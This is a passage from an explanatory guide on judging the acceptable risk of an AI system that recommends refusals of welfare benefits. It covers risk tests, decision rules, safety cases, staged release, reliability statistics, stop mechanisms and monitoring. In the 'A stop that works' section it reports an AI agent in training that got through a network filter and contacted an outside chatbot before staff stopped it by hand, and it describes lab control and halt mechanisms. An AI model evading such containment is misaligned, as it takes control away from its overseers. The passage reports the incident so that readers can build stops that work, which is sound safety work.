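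The draft is about risks to people and is not meant for managing an organisation's own risks. Companies can easily confuse the two. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes an established method that sets the limit of acceptable risk at what an organisation can bear without endangering its own stability. By that standard, a thousand wrongful refusals could be acceptable because the software company would probably survive them, even though some of the applicants would lose their homes.

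The office can decline to use a system that the company considers acceptable. The company judges the product for all its customers, but the office knows how many of its own applicants have no savings to live on while they appeal.

### Five tests of acceptability

Some industries have fixed limits on risk. According to Ziosi and colleagues, British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable, and one below one in a million "broadly acceptable". Neither the AI Act nor the draft standard has a comparable number for wrongful refusals. Developers of the most capable AI models often use capability thresholds instead, adding safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. These thresholds are of little use to the office, because a system can violate an applicant's rights without having any dangerous capabilities.

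A more flexible test is whether the risk has been reduced to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under this test in English law, an organisation may omit a safety measure only if the burden of taking it is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

Suppose the system recommends 30,000 refusals a year, 200 of them wrongful, and a wrongful refusal causes €4,000 of harm on average. Having a second caseworker review every refusal at €10 a file would cost €300,000 and catch 150 wrongful ones. That is €2,000 for each one caught, so the review is worth its cost. A third reviewer would cost about the same but catch only 30 of the remaining 50, or about €10,000 for each one caught. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the third review, because it costs 2.5 times the harm it prevents. Under ALARP the office might still have to pay for it, because 2.5 times may not count as grossly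 disproportionate.

The result depends heavily on the failure rate. If there were only 20 wrongful refusals a year and the second caseworker caught 15, preventing each of those 15 would cost €20,000, five times the harm it would have caused.

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act was stricter, requiring providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable because a provider can always add one more safeguard. They pointed to medical devices, where the Commission had insisted on the same phrase and had not allowed economic considerations. Certification bodies then complained that they could not tell where risk reduction should stop, and some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost analyses in a separate document.

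The final EU AI Act is a compromise. Legislators adopted the European Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible" and limited Article 9 to risks that providers can reasonably reduce. They left out Parliament's wording that risks be "reasonably" judged acceptable, so it remains unclear how far a company may cite cost as a reason to stop reducing risk.

Another test is whether the new system is at least as safe as what it replaces. European transport regulation calls this test GAMAB, an abbreviation of the French for "globally at least as good". If caseworkers without the system wrongly refuse 1,000 people a year, a system that wrongly refuses 200 passes. But a group can be worse off even when the total falls. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 people refused by caseworkers wrote in a second language, compared with 120 of the 200 refused with the system. Wrongful refusals would fall by 80% overall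 but triple for that group, so the office should apply the test to every group large enough to measure.

The office should also compare every version with the same baseline, the old process as measured before launch. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI developers compare a new model with human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's, and warn that risk can then rise step by step without anyone noticing. If the office accepted each new version with up to 5% more wrongful refusals than the last, ten updates could raise wrongful refusals by 63% (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63).

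A benefit-risk test weighs the system's remaining risk against its usefulness. Safety measures can reduce that usefulness. For example, a surgical device that cuts tissue with electric current would be safer at low power, but it would no longer work. The test can also count against releasing a system if its risk still outweighs its benefits after its makers have done everything feasible to reduce that risk. The test's weakness is that one group may get the benefits while another bears the risk. Faster decisions on applications help most applicants, for example, but do not compensate those who are wrongly refused.

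Van Lier and colleagues address this problem directly. They consider residual risk acceptable only if it is limited, justified and modifiable:

- **Limited** means that there are credible limits to the harm. Besides likelihood and severity, the assessor considers how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, how long the effects last, whether anyone can reverse them, and whether small harms could accumulate.
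- **Justified** means that the organisation can publicly defend who bears the risk, who had the power to accept it, and who can get protection or redress. If applicants do not object, that proves little, because they may lack information or have nowhere else to apply.
- **Modifiable** means that the organisation can change its judgement as conditions change. Hotter summers, for example, have made some playground equipment hot enough to burn children, although it was safe when it was built.

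Van Lier and colleagues developed this standard for robots that keep learning, but nothing in it is specific to robots. It contains no numbers, so two honest assessors could apply it to the same system and disagree. The benefits office could combine this standard with the other tests by requiring that no measurable group fares worse than before, adding safeguards until the next one would be grossly disproportionate, and then asking whether it could defend the result to the people it might wrongly refuse.

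### Decision rules for unknown probabilities

All of these tests are hard to apply when nobody knows how often the system will fail. Decision theory offers several rules for such cases, and they can lead to different choices.

The office can release the system for all applications at once, release it in stages so that it can stop early, or carry on without it. Staff estimate an 80% chance that the failure rate will turn out to be low, a 15% chance that it will be medium and a 5% chance that it will be high. They give each option a points score for each of these cases, with carrying on without the system set at zero.

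| Option | Low failure rate | Medium | High | Expected value | Largest regret | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 9 | 2 | −30 | **6.0** | 30 | −30 |
| Staged release | 5.5 | 3 | −4 | 4.65 | **4** | −4 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | **0** |

The expected value is the average of the scores, weighted by the odds. For full release it is 0.8 × 9 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × (−30) = 6.0, the highest of the three options. This rule uses all the office's estimates of the odds, and it works well for organisations that make many similar decisions. Over 20 unrelated decisions like this one, full release would score about 120 points and staged release 93, even though full release would go badly wrong about once. But the office is launching only one system, and an applicant who loses a flat gains nothing from good results elsewhere.

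The choice also depends on the chance of a high failure rate, which the office has largely guessed. If that chance were 10% instead of 5%, and the chance of a low failure rate were 75%, the expected value would be 4.05 for full release and 4.18 for staged release. A clean test of 3,000 files cannot show whether 5% or 10% is right.

Regret is the difference between an option's score and the best score possible at the same failure rate. If the failure rate is high, no release has the best score, 0, so staged release has a regret of 4 and full release has a regret of 30. If the failure rate is low, full release has the best score, 9, so staged release has a regret of 3.5 and no release has a regret of 9. The minimax regret rule, proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage, is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is staged release, whose largest regret is 4, compared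 with 9 for no release and 30 for full release. Decision-makers can apply the rule without estimating how likely each failure rate is, and it accounts for missed benefits as well as harm.

The rule's weakness is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose the office could also reject the system and pay for an independent study. This would score −5 at a low or medium failure rate but 6 at a high one, because the company would have to pay compensation. The best score at a high failure rate would then be 6, which would raise the largest regret for staged release to 10. The largest regret would stay at 9 for no release and would be 14 for the study. The rule would now favour no release, although the scores for staged release and no release would not have changed.

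Under the worst-case rule, the office compares only the lowest scores and decides against release. This is reasonable if the harm would be catastrophic or irreversible, especially if the people at risk had no say. But if not releasing a system always scores zero, the rule forbids every system that could do any net harm, however unlikely the harm or large the benefit.

The score of zero for no release needs checking. If many caseworkers were about to retire and the queue was certain to grow, no release might score −5 at every failure rate. Staged release would then be the choice under this rule too, because its worst case is −4.

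The office can also calculate how far off its odds would have to be to change the decision. If the chance of a medium failure rate stays at 15%, staged release has a higher expected value than no release unless the chance of a high failure rate exceeds about 54%. So the case for staged release over no release is fairly robust, but the case for full release depends on whether a small probability is 5% or 10%. Climate and disaster planners use a more elaborate version of this method, called robust decision making, which tests each option against many possible futures.

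A decision rule cannot account for an outcome that is missing from the decision table. In *AI under great uncertainty*, Nordström (2021) argues that decision theory with a fixed list of options and outcomes suits public-sector AI poorly, because decision-makers do not know everything that could happen. Waiting for more information may not help either, and delay has its own drawbacks. Nordström recommends building regular reviews into the decision and paying attention to how people describe the problem. "The test found no errors" and "up to 200 people a year could wrongly lose their benefits" can describe the same result but may lead to different decisions, so the decision-maker should see both.

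### Precaution and its critics

The precautionary principle is to err on the side of caution when a new technology's risks are uncertain. Under EU law, it can justify protective measures before scientists have proved harm. In its strictest form, which resembles the worst-case rule, the office would not launch the system until the company had shown it to be safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this strict form gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. If caseworkers without AI wrongly refuse 1,000 people a year, rejecting a better system out of caution would leave those people unprotected. Critics also argue that the principle favours familiar harms over new ones, and that people learn to make a technology safe partly by using it.

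Defenders reply that few people hold the strict version. A 2000 European Commission policy statement called for precautionary measures to be proportionate, to take account of the costs of both action and inaction, and to change as evidence improves. Sunstein's objection is much weaker against this version, and it doesn't apply to a rule about who has to produce the evidence. The office can require the company to test for a suspected harm without assuming that the harm exists.

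Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggest combining precaution with ALARP. A provider could consider cost, but it would not weigh costs and risks equally, and it would resolve doubts in favour of safety. In the review example, the office does not know whether a second caseworker would catch 15 wrongful refusals a year or 150. It would assume 150, pay for the review and reconsider after a year.

### Whether harm to rights can be a number

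The scores in the table assume that the office can add and subtract harm to people. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission held that nobody could quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least not in money. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, accept that a sum in euros makes little sense for freedom of expression or the rule of law. But they note that courts do award money for some violations. For example, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad.

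One proposal is to rank harms by severity instead of pricing them. The office could agree that losing a home is worse than going a month without money, which is worse than a week's delay, without deciding how many delays equal one lost home. Courts make similar rankings when they decide which of two rights should prevail in a case.

Ranking also avoids a problem with multiplying probability by severity. Suppose staff give a week's delay a severity of 1 and the loss of a home a severity of 500. If 1,000 people a year wait an extra week and one loses a home, the delays score 1,000 and the lost home 500, so the office would deal with the delays first. Under the "severity-first" approach that Gasiola and colleagues favour, the office would start with the harms above a chosen level of severity and only then consider how likely each one is. They argue that this fits the AI Act, which bans some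 uses because of how serious the harm is, even if it would rarely occur. However, the approach can neglect small harms that affect many people.

Gasiola and colleagues also warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider or deployer chooses the calculation method that makes its system look safest. A company might estimate the probability of harm as the share of tests in which harm occurred. It would then have a reason to test very little, because any harm it never observed would be assigned zero probability. Requiring an upper bound on the probability removes this incentive, because fewer tests give a higher bound. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability.

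Other scholars doubt that better calculation can settle whether a risk is acceptable. In *AI's Risky Business*, Budish (2021) argues that numbers give AI governance a false certainty, because the technology changes quickly and a system that works well for one population may harm another. The choice of method also determines which harms and experts count. Budish therefore prefers qualitative judgements reached by discussion among everyone affected, while accepting that the results will be less predictable. In *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that mathematics alone cannot define "safe" for a system, and that developers need to give affected people a way to help set the criteria.

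Qualitative judgements can be manipulated too. A company can call a risk "low" or a safeguard "disproportionate" without giving a figure to check, and it can choose which advice centres to invite to the discussion. The two sides mostly disagree about severity and fairness rather than about counting. The office can count wrongful refusals and delays, rank their severity with the help of applicants and advice centres, and publish the counts, the ranking and the reasons separately, so that readers who disagree with the ranking can still use the counts.

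### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have long prepared them. The writer starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims that together would make it true, and gives evidence for each. Unlike a folder of test reports, a safety case shows why the evidence is supposed to be enough, so a reader can look for the weakest step.

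The benefits office's main claim might be that version 3.2 will wrongly recommend refusal for no more than 200 eligible people a year. The evidence is the test of 3,000 files, in which staff found no failures. This supports the claim only if the files were representative, staff would have recognised any failure, and neither the system nor outside conditions change.

If the office is 90% confident in each of these four assumptions, and they are independent, it can be only 66% confident that all four hold (0.9⁴). If they are related, that figure could be from 60% to 90%. The statistical bound's 95% confidence is separate and applies only if the assumptions are true.

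Doubt about the assumptions can matter more than the test result. Suppose the failure rate is 0.1% if all four assumptions hold and 2% if any of them fails. The office is 66% confident that all four hold, so the expected failure rate is 0.66 × 0.1% + 0.34 × 2%, or about 0.75%. That is 1,500 people a year, more than seven times the number in the main claim. The office would learn more from checking its weakest assumption than from adding a thousand more files to the test. For example, it already knows that its archive contained no unfinished applications, so it should either limit the claim to complete ones or lower its confidence.

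A good statement of confidence gives a figure or a plain description for each assumption, the reason for it, and what evidence would change it. The figures are judgements, so two people should set them separately before comparing them. If one says 90% and the other 50%, the safety case should report both figures, because an average of 70% would hide the disagreement.

Safety cases can fail when the people writing them set out to confirm what they already believe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe. To guard against this, the office could pay someone outside the project to write the strongest case against launch and require the project team to answer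 each point in writing.

### Who should sign, and what the record should contain

The company's management should sign off on the product, and the head of the benefits office should sign off on its use there. Neither should delegate this to the project manager, who may have promised a launch date. Whoever signs needs the authority to refuse and enough time to read the objections.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: risk ownership, support and monitoring, assurance, and oversight. It concerns providers of general-purpose AI models, but the benefits office could divide its work the same way. The head of casework could own the risk of wrongful refusals, a small risk team could support and monitor the work, and internal auditors could check it independently. The board would oversee all of them and make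 sure they had enough staff and access to information.

These people do not bear the main risk, which raises a question of legitimacy. Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that engineers or standards bodies have the standing to decide alone what risk is acceptable for society. They quote a document on precaution in which the European Commission called this judgement "an eminently political responsibility". Parliament proposed involving outside experts and stakeholders, where relevant, in reducing risks, but the final Article 9 does not include this. The office can still ask applicants and advice centres for a written opinion and publish its reply. Asking them to sign would be unfair, because it would make them share responsibility for a system they cannot control.

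Punzi and colleagues list questions that a provider's records should answer under Article 9, including how it defines acceptable residual risk and what residual risk each hazard leaves. They also ask which foreseeable risks the provider cannot reasonably reduce. This matters because Article 9 does not cover such risks, so the company could leave a serious one out of its judgement altogether. The office should include these risks in its own decision. Its record should contain:

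- the version of the system, its intended use and the operating limits
- the acceptability criteria, with proof that the office set them before it saw the results
- the residual risk from each hazard and from all of them together, including risks that nobody can reasonably reduce
- the options, scores and odds it considered, the decision rule it used, and what it would have chosen under the other rules
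- who bears the remaining risk and how they can appeal or get compensation
- its confidence in each main assumption, and any disagreement about it
- the names of those who decided, the objections they heard and their replies
- the date on which the approval expires, and the findings that would end it sooner

For the decision in the table, the office might record that it chose staged release because it did not trust its estimate of a 5% chance of a high failure rate. If the head of casework voted for no release, the record should give their reasons in their own words. If the failure rate turns out to be high, the next review can start with those reasons.

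## Limiting the harm an unforeseen failure can do

The benefits office chose staged release because it did not trust its own estimate of how likely a failure was. In a staged release, the office puts a system into use in steps, each larger than the last and conditional on the results so far. This limits the harm from a failure even if nobody predicted it. Other protections have the same advantage, but each involves a trade-off, and any of them can look complete in a document and then fail when the office needs it.

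| Protection | The choice | The cost | Sign that it exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | How big each step is, and which results allow the next | Most applicants wait longer for a better service | The plan has dates for each step but no result that would delay one |
| Operating limits | Which cases the system may not handle | Caseworkers decide those cases by hand | The limits have never kept a file out |
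| Reversible decisions | How long to wait before a refusal takes effect | Some people receive money they must repay | Nobody has timed a reversal |
| Fallback | How many files staff must be able to decide without the system | Wages and practice time | The only rehearsal was a meeting |
| Stop | Who may stop the system, and on what evidence | False alarms interrupt the service | Nobody has ever stopped the live system |
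| More than one system | Which decisions need a second method or supplier | A second contract | Both products run on the same language model |

### Releasing the system in steps

Suppose 5% of applications claim a heating supplement that starts in October. The pilot ran in summer, so it included no such claims, and the system wrongly recommends refusing them all. Applicants have a month to appeal and the office needs another month to decide, so the office notices the fault after about eight weeks. If caseworkers followed the system's recommendations, the office would by then have wrongly refused 1,540 people if it used the system for every application, or 154 if it used it for 10% of them.

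The office should choose the 10% by lottery. OpenAI and Anthropic have released models first to selected partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That lets a company start with users who can cope with problems, but those users may not resemble later ones. If the office started with simple online applications, a first stage with no problems found would be evidence only about that kind of application. Each stage also has to last longer than eight weeks, or the office will approve the next one before any wrongful refusals come to light.

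### How far clean use supports wider use

Suppose the pilot of 5,000 applications had no wrongful refusals. The rule of three then puts the upper bound at 0.06%, or 120 people a year. The office can also use Bayesian statistics to estimate how likely the next *m* applications are to be free of wrongful refusals. This method starts with a prior, which is the probability assigned to each possible failure rate before seeing the results, and updates it with those results. Someone with no prior knowledge might use a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

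The answer follows from a simple argument. Give each application a random number between 0 and 1, and let the system fail whenever that number is below its failure rate, *p*. Under a uniform prior, *p* is also a random number between 0 and 1. After *n* applications there are *n* + 1 such numbers, including *p*, and each is equally likely to be the smallest. The system has had no failures exactly when *p* is the smallest, so the chance of *n* clean uses is 1/(*n* + 1). By the same argument, the chance of *n* + *m* clean uses is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next *m* uses will be clean if the first *n* were:

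(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

If *m* equals *n*, this probability is just over one half. So when an organisation doubles the total use of a system that has never failed, there is about an even chance of a failure along the way. For 90% confidence that the next *m* uses will be free of failures, *m* can be at most (*n* + 1)/9, or about a ninth of the failure-free uses so far.

| Applications after the pilot | Time at full use | Chance of no wrongful refusal |
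|---|---|---|
| 555 | One day | 90% |
| 3,850 | One week | 57% |
| 5,000 | Nine days | 50% |
| 50,000 | Three months | 9% |
| 200,000 | One year | 2.4% |

The system will probably make at least one error during the year, but that does not make a disaster likely. With the same prior, the expected number of wrongful refusals is about 40.

Nor do small steps improve the odds for the year as a whole. Covering the next 200,000 applications would take about 35 steps at 90% confidence each, and the chance that all 35 would be clean is again about 2.5% (0.9³⁵). Small steps reduce the number of people who meet a fault before the office can react. If one failure could kill somebody, even 90% confidence may be too low. The office can correct most wrongful refusals, so it could reasonably double total use at each stage:

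- 10% of applications for 13 weeks, or 5,000
- 25% for about ten weeks, or 10,000
- 50% for about ten weeks, or 20,000
- all applications

There is an even chance of a wrongful refusal in the first stage, so staff should agree beforehand how they will respond to one. The chance of three or more is only about one in eight. Staff could therefore correct and investigate a single wrongful refusal, but call a halt after three.

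The formula depends on the same assumptions as the rule of three, and also on a uniform prior. Under that prior, a failure rate above 50% is as likely as one below 50%, which few people would believe of software that had passed 3,000 test files.

### Conservative Bayesian methods

A more realistic prior is hard to justify in full. An assessor may have good grounds for being 80% sure that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, but none for saying how the remaining 20% of the probability is spread over higher failure rates. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the beliefs the assessor can defend. It takes the least favourable result from all the priors consistent with those beliefs.

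This can make a large difference, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) show in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean uses give about 90% confidence that the next 500 will be clean. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rates: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Under the least favourable prior that matches those probabilities, the same confidence takes 49,322 clean uses. The benefits office would therefore need about three months of full use without a failure to justify less than one more day.

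The uniform prior spreads its probability over all the higher failure rates, and a clean run soon makes most of them implausible. The least favourable prior puts almost all its probability on a single rate, about one in 4,400 in this example. A system with that rate could pass a long test without failing and still have about an 11% chance of failing at least once in the next 500 uses. The figure of 49,322 clean uses is not a general requirement, because an assessor with strong evidence of reliability could justify stronger beliefs and would need fewer.

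Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that, after a fault is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. A company will be tempted to restart the count of failure-free uses from zero instead. Keeping one failure in the record raises the total number of uses needed from 4,602 to 9,450 with the uniform prior, and from 49,322 to 54,417 with the conservative one. If the assessor's beliefs are weak enough, no amount of failure-free use after a single failure can restore the required confidence.

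Even these calculations assume that failures are independent. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work which found that small departures from independence can change the conservative results considerably.

### Evidence from another setting

When conditions change, organisations often either count all their past experience or discard it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes a middle course, using the example of a driverless car that has driven through winter in one city and now faces summer there. The assessor is 80% sure, for each season, that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 scenarios, and 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The assessor wants to know how confident to be that the summer failure rate is at most one in 1,000.

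With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, the conservative estimate of confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to only about 89.9%, the same gain that roughly 120 more summer scenarios would give. More winter driving would add little, because the assessor's initial beliefs limit how high the confidence can go.

These numbers come from a worked example, not from real driving, and the ratio will differ elsewhere. If the same ratio applied to the benefits office after a rule change, the 5,000 pilot applications would count as about 600, and the step the office could take with 90% confidence would shrink from 555 applications to 67. The example also assumes that the new setting is probably no worse than the old one and that the software stays the same. An office with harder cases or new software has less reason to reuse its record.

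### Operating limits and a fallback

Because evidence carries over so poorly to new conditions, the operating limits (the stated conditions within which staff may use the system) should match the conditions in which it has been tried. If they allowed only benefits that appeared in the pilot, every claim for the heating supplement would go to a caseworker, and the unforeseen fault would harm nobody. Caseworkers would, however, have to decide 10,000 applications a year by hand. The software should enforce the limits itself, since a caseworker with a long queue may overlook a line in the manual.

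*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a study of AI in power grids, transport and other essential services, distinguishes a person who can override a system from one who must approve its actions beforehand. The benefits office has the second arrangement, but it will drift towards the first if caseworkers approve recommendations without reading the files. The paper also warns that stress and too much information impair human judgement in a crisis. Handing control back to people therefore works only if they have practised taking over.

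Staff also need enough time to do the work when an AI system fails. Suppose an office's 80 caseworkers each decide 11 files a day with the system and eight without it. During an outage they would decide 3,200 files a week, while 3,850 would arrive. After four weeks they would have a backlog of 2,600 files, which would take about five weeks to clear once the system returned.

With the system running, 70 caseworkers could just keep up with the work, so the office could save ten salaries. But with only 70 caseworkers, the backlog would grow by 1,050 files a week in an outage, and they would have no spare time to clear it afterwards. The fallback therefore costs ten salaries, which a manager looking for savings may see as waste. To check that the fallback still works, the office could switch the system off for one ordinary day every three months and count the files that staff decide.

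### Reversible decisions

A wrongful refusal does less harm if the office can undo it before the applicant misses a rent payment. But paying €400 during a waiting period for each of 30,000 refusals a year would cost €12 million before repayments. That is 15 times the €800,000 of harm from 200 wrongful refusals at €4,000 each. The office could instead pay only people who appeal and have no savings, and let existing payments continue until a caseworker has reviewed the decision. This would cost far less but would not help people who never appeal.

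The office can reverse decisions in bulk only if it knows which version of the system influenced each one. It could then reopen every refusal influenced by a faulty version without waiting for appeals. A good exercise is to choose 50 old refusals, pretend that a fault caused them, and time how long staff take to find the files, decide the cases again and prepare the payments. Reopening a case may not restore a lost home, so refusals that could lead to somebody losing their home should have the longest delay before they take effect.

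### A stop that works

In September 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was training found a gap in a network filter and began sending questions to a chatbot on the internet. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. An organisation that tests only its alarms could miss a fault in the automatic stop.

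OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts the output of research models within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that the halt acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If Control Room fails, the models' output stops as well. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from temporarily stored permissions, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

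The benefits office could use the same principle. Its system would request a permission signal from a small separate program every minute and stop if none came. Any fault in that program would also interrupt the service, which is tolerable if the fallback works. The stop should also hold unsent letters, because refusals already in the print queue would otherwise still go out. With 770 applications in an eight-hour working day, a delay of two and a half hours in stopping the system would result in about 240 more recommendations.

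The AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. The safe state depends on the system. When Waymo's taxis stopped during the San Francisco power cut, some blocked the road. A very large model may also be hard to stop. Stan cites experts who note that such models run in data centres around the world, and that the company may not control all of them.

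### More than one system

If two systems each wrongly recommend refusal in 0.1% of cases, and the office refuses only when both agree, independent errors would coincide about once in a million applications. The office would then wrongly refuse one person every five years instead of 200 a year. But if half of each system's errors came from a shared weakness, such as the same language model misreading the same kind of payslip, the office would still wrongly refuse 100 people a year.

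Before paying for a second system, the office should run both systems on the same few thousand difficult files and count how often they fail together. If they share most of their errors, a caseworker who decides some files without seeing any recommendation would be a better second method. The office could also split applications evenly between two suppliers, so that a sudden fault in one product would affect only half the applicants, though this would not prevent errors.

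### Reviews and waiting periods at AI companies

AI companies apply some of these protections to their own research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to customers. According to 日本時事新聞, a safety review must examine both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage.

OpenAI's protections change as a model moves from research to internal use. In research, the company relies mainly on isolating models from the internet and monitoring them, because it does not yet trust their training alone to prevent harm. Once staff use a model in their work, it can reach the internet and the company's source code, so tests of its behaviour matter more. An internal group may check the decisions and a board committee oversees them, so the judgement stays largely inside the company. OpenAI's *Towards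 safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", so the structured evidence for such reviews is still incomplete.

Anthropic has added a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. This is meant to slow the process in which each AI model helps build the next. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, presents the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because of AI's benefits, but would like the law to require all leading companies to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

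A 14-day wait would probably delay AI progress only slightly. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that such a wait, if kept up throughout a period of very fast progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delays are about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work. All of these estimates are very uncertain.

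Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer wholly inadequate because even six generations of models would add only 84 days of delay. Both criticisms concern the length of the delay, but a short wait could still be useful if researchers found a serious flaw during it. However, 14 days leaves little time to find a flaw that appears only after long use.

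### Sandboxes and pre-approved changes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops or tests a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The AI Act requires every EU country to set up a sandbox for AI or take part in a joint one. Companies that keep to the agreed plan and follow the regulator's guidance in good faith face no fines under the Act, but they remain liable for harm to others. The regulator can suspend the tests if there is no adequate way to reduce a serious risk.

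The Act also allows some tests in real conditions outside a sandbox for up to six months, which can be extended once by another six. Participants must normally give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. A sandbox lets the regulator see problems early, but a small supervised trial provides little evidence about rare failures. The prediction formula gives 90% confidence that 1,000 cases without a failure will be followed by another 111 without one.

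The United States has a different arrangement for medical devices that contain AI. Since the law changed in December 2022, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes each change, how the manufacturer will test and introduce it, and its likely benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. For example, it might retrain a program on images from a new scanner, as long as accuracy on a separate set of images stays above a fixed level.

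The benefits office could put a similar list in its contract. The company might be allowed to correct how the system reads dates once the corrected version processes 3,000 new files without errors, but would need the office's approval to replace the language model. Such a list saves time on expected changes but offers less protection against their unexpected side effects, so the company should still apply an approved change to 10% of applications before the rest.

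### Release as an experiment on the public

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) that introducing a new technology is a social experiment, because people can learn about some of its effects only by using it. Using the ethics of medical research as a model, he derives 16 conditions from the principles of avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy and acting justly. Several match the protections above, such as containing risks, scaling up deliberately and being able to stop. Others require that the people in the experiment know about it and can influence it and withdraw, that vulnerable people have extra protection, and that a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment.

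The benefits office would struggle to meet the condition on withdrawal because its applicants need the money and cannot go to another office. It could let them ask for a decision by a caseworker alone, but they would hardly have a free choice if that decision took three weeks longer. If people with complicated lives opt out most often, the office will also learn little from the trial about how the system would treat them. Approval by the elected body that supervises the office would help, though a majority can approve risks that fall mostly on a minority.

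Critics of slow release point out that delay also harms people. Suppose caseworkers alone wrongly refuse 1,000 people a year and the system would reduce this to 200. During the first three stages of the schedule above, 95,000 applications would still go through the old process, which would wrongly refuse about 380 more people than the system would. If the heating fault existed, the small first stage would spare 1,386 people. Judged by the number of people harmed alone, the schedule is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault that large is above roughly 27%.

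The objection is strong when good evidence already shows that a system is better. Here, the system is only predicted to prevent 800 wrongful refusals a year, and the staged release is partly a way to check that prediction. The office could still shorten the delay by running the first stage at 20% for nine weeks instead of 10% for 13. About 110 people would then miss out on a better decision during that stage, instead of 180, but the heating fault would affect 308 people before anyone noticed it, instead of 154.

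## Monitoring systems in use and reporting incidents

Introducing a system in a small first stage limits the harm from a fault only if somebody notices it. Monitoring a system in use can reveal failures that the assessment and tests missed. Once staff have one example, they can define the failure, search past cases for it and count how often it happens. With weak monitoring, staff may not find the first example for years.

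### How long a rare failure stays hidden

Suppose the benefits system wrongly recommends refusal once in every 10,000 applications, and caseworkers follow the recommendation. The office receives 548 applications on an average calendar day, so it wrongly refuses somebody about every 18 days. If 2% of these people report the error, the first report will come, on average, after about 50 wrongful refusals, which takes about two and a half years.

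The chance of a report in the first year is about one in three, and a single report may look like an isolated mistake. If staff suspected a pattern only after three reports, they would wait seven and a half years on average.

Random checks, in which a caseworker decides a case again without seeing the recommendation, shorten the wait.

| Monitoring | Average wait for the first known case | Wrongful refusals by then |
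|---|---|---|
| Complaints from 2% of those affected | 912 days | 50 |
| The same, plus checks of 3,000 random applications a year | 526 days | 29 |
| Complaints from 4% of those affected | 456 days | 25 |
| Complaints from 2%, plus checks of 3,000 random refusals a year | 155 days | 8 |

Reviewers find more wrongful refusals if they check only refused applications, because no checks are used on approved ones. With 30,000 refusals a year, 3,000 checks would cover 10% of the wrongful ones, compared with 1.5% if the checks were spread over all applications. Either approach would cost €30,000 a year at €10 a file. The figures in the table are correct only if reviewers recognise every error. If they caught only 80%, the 155 days would become 185.

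Unlike complaints, the checks also provide an estimate of the failure rate. If a year of checks finds three wrongful refusals among 3,000, the best estimate is 30 among all 30,000, though the true number could be from about 6 to 88. The office still needs to check a smaller sample of its other decisions, since checking refusals cannot reveal people who waited weeks because of a needless "check" decision.

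### From a log entry to a correction

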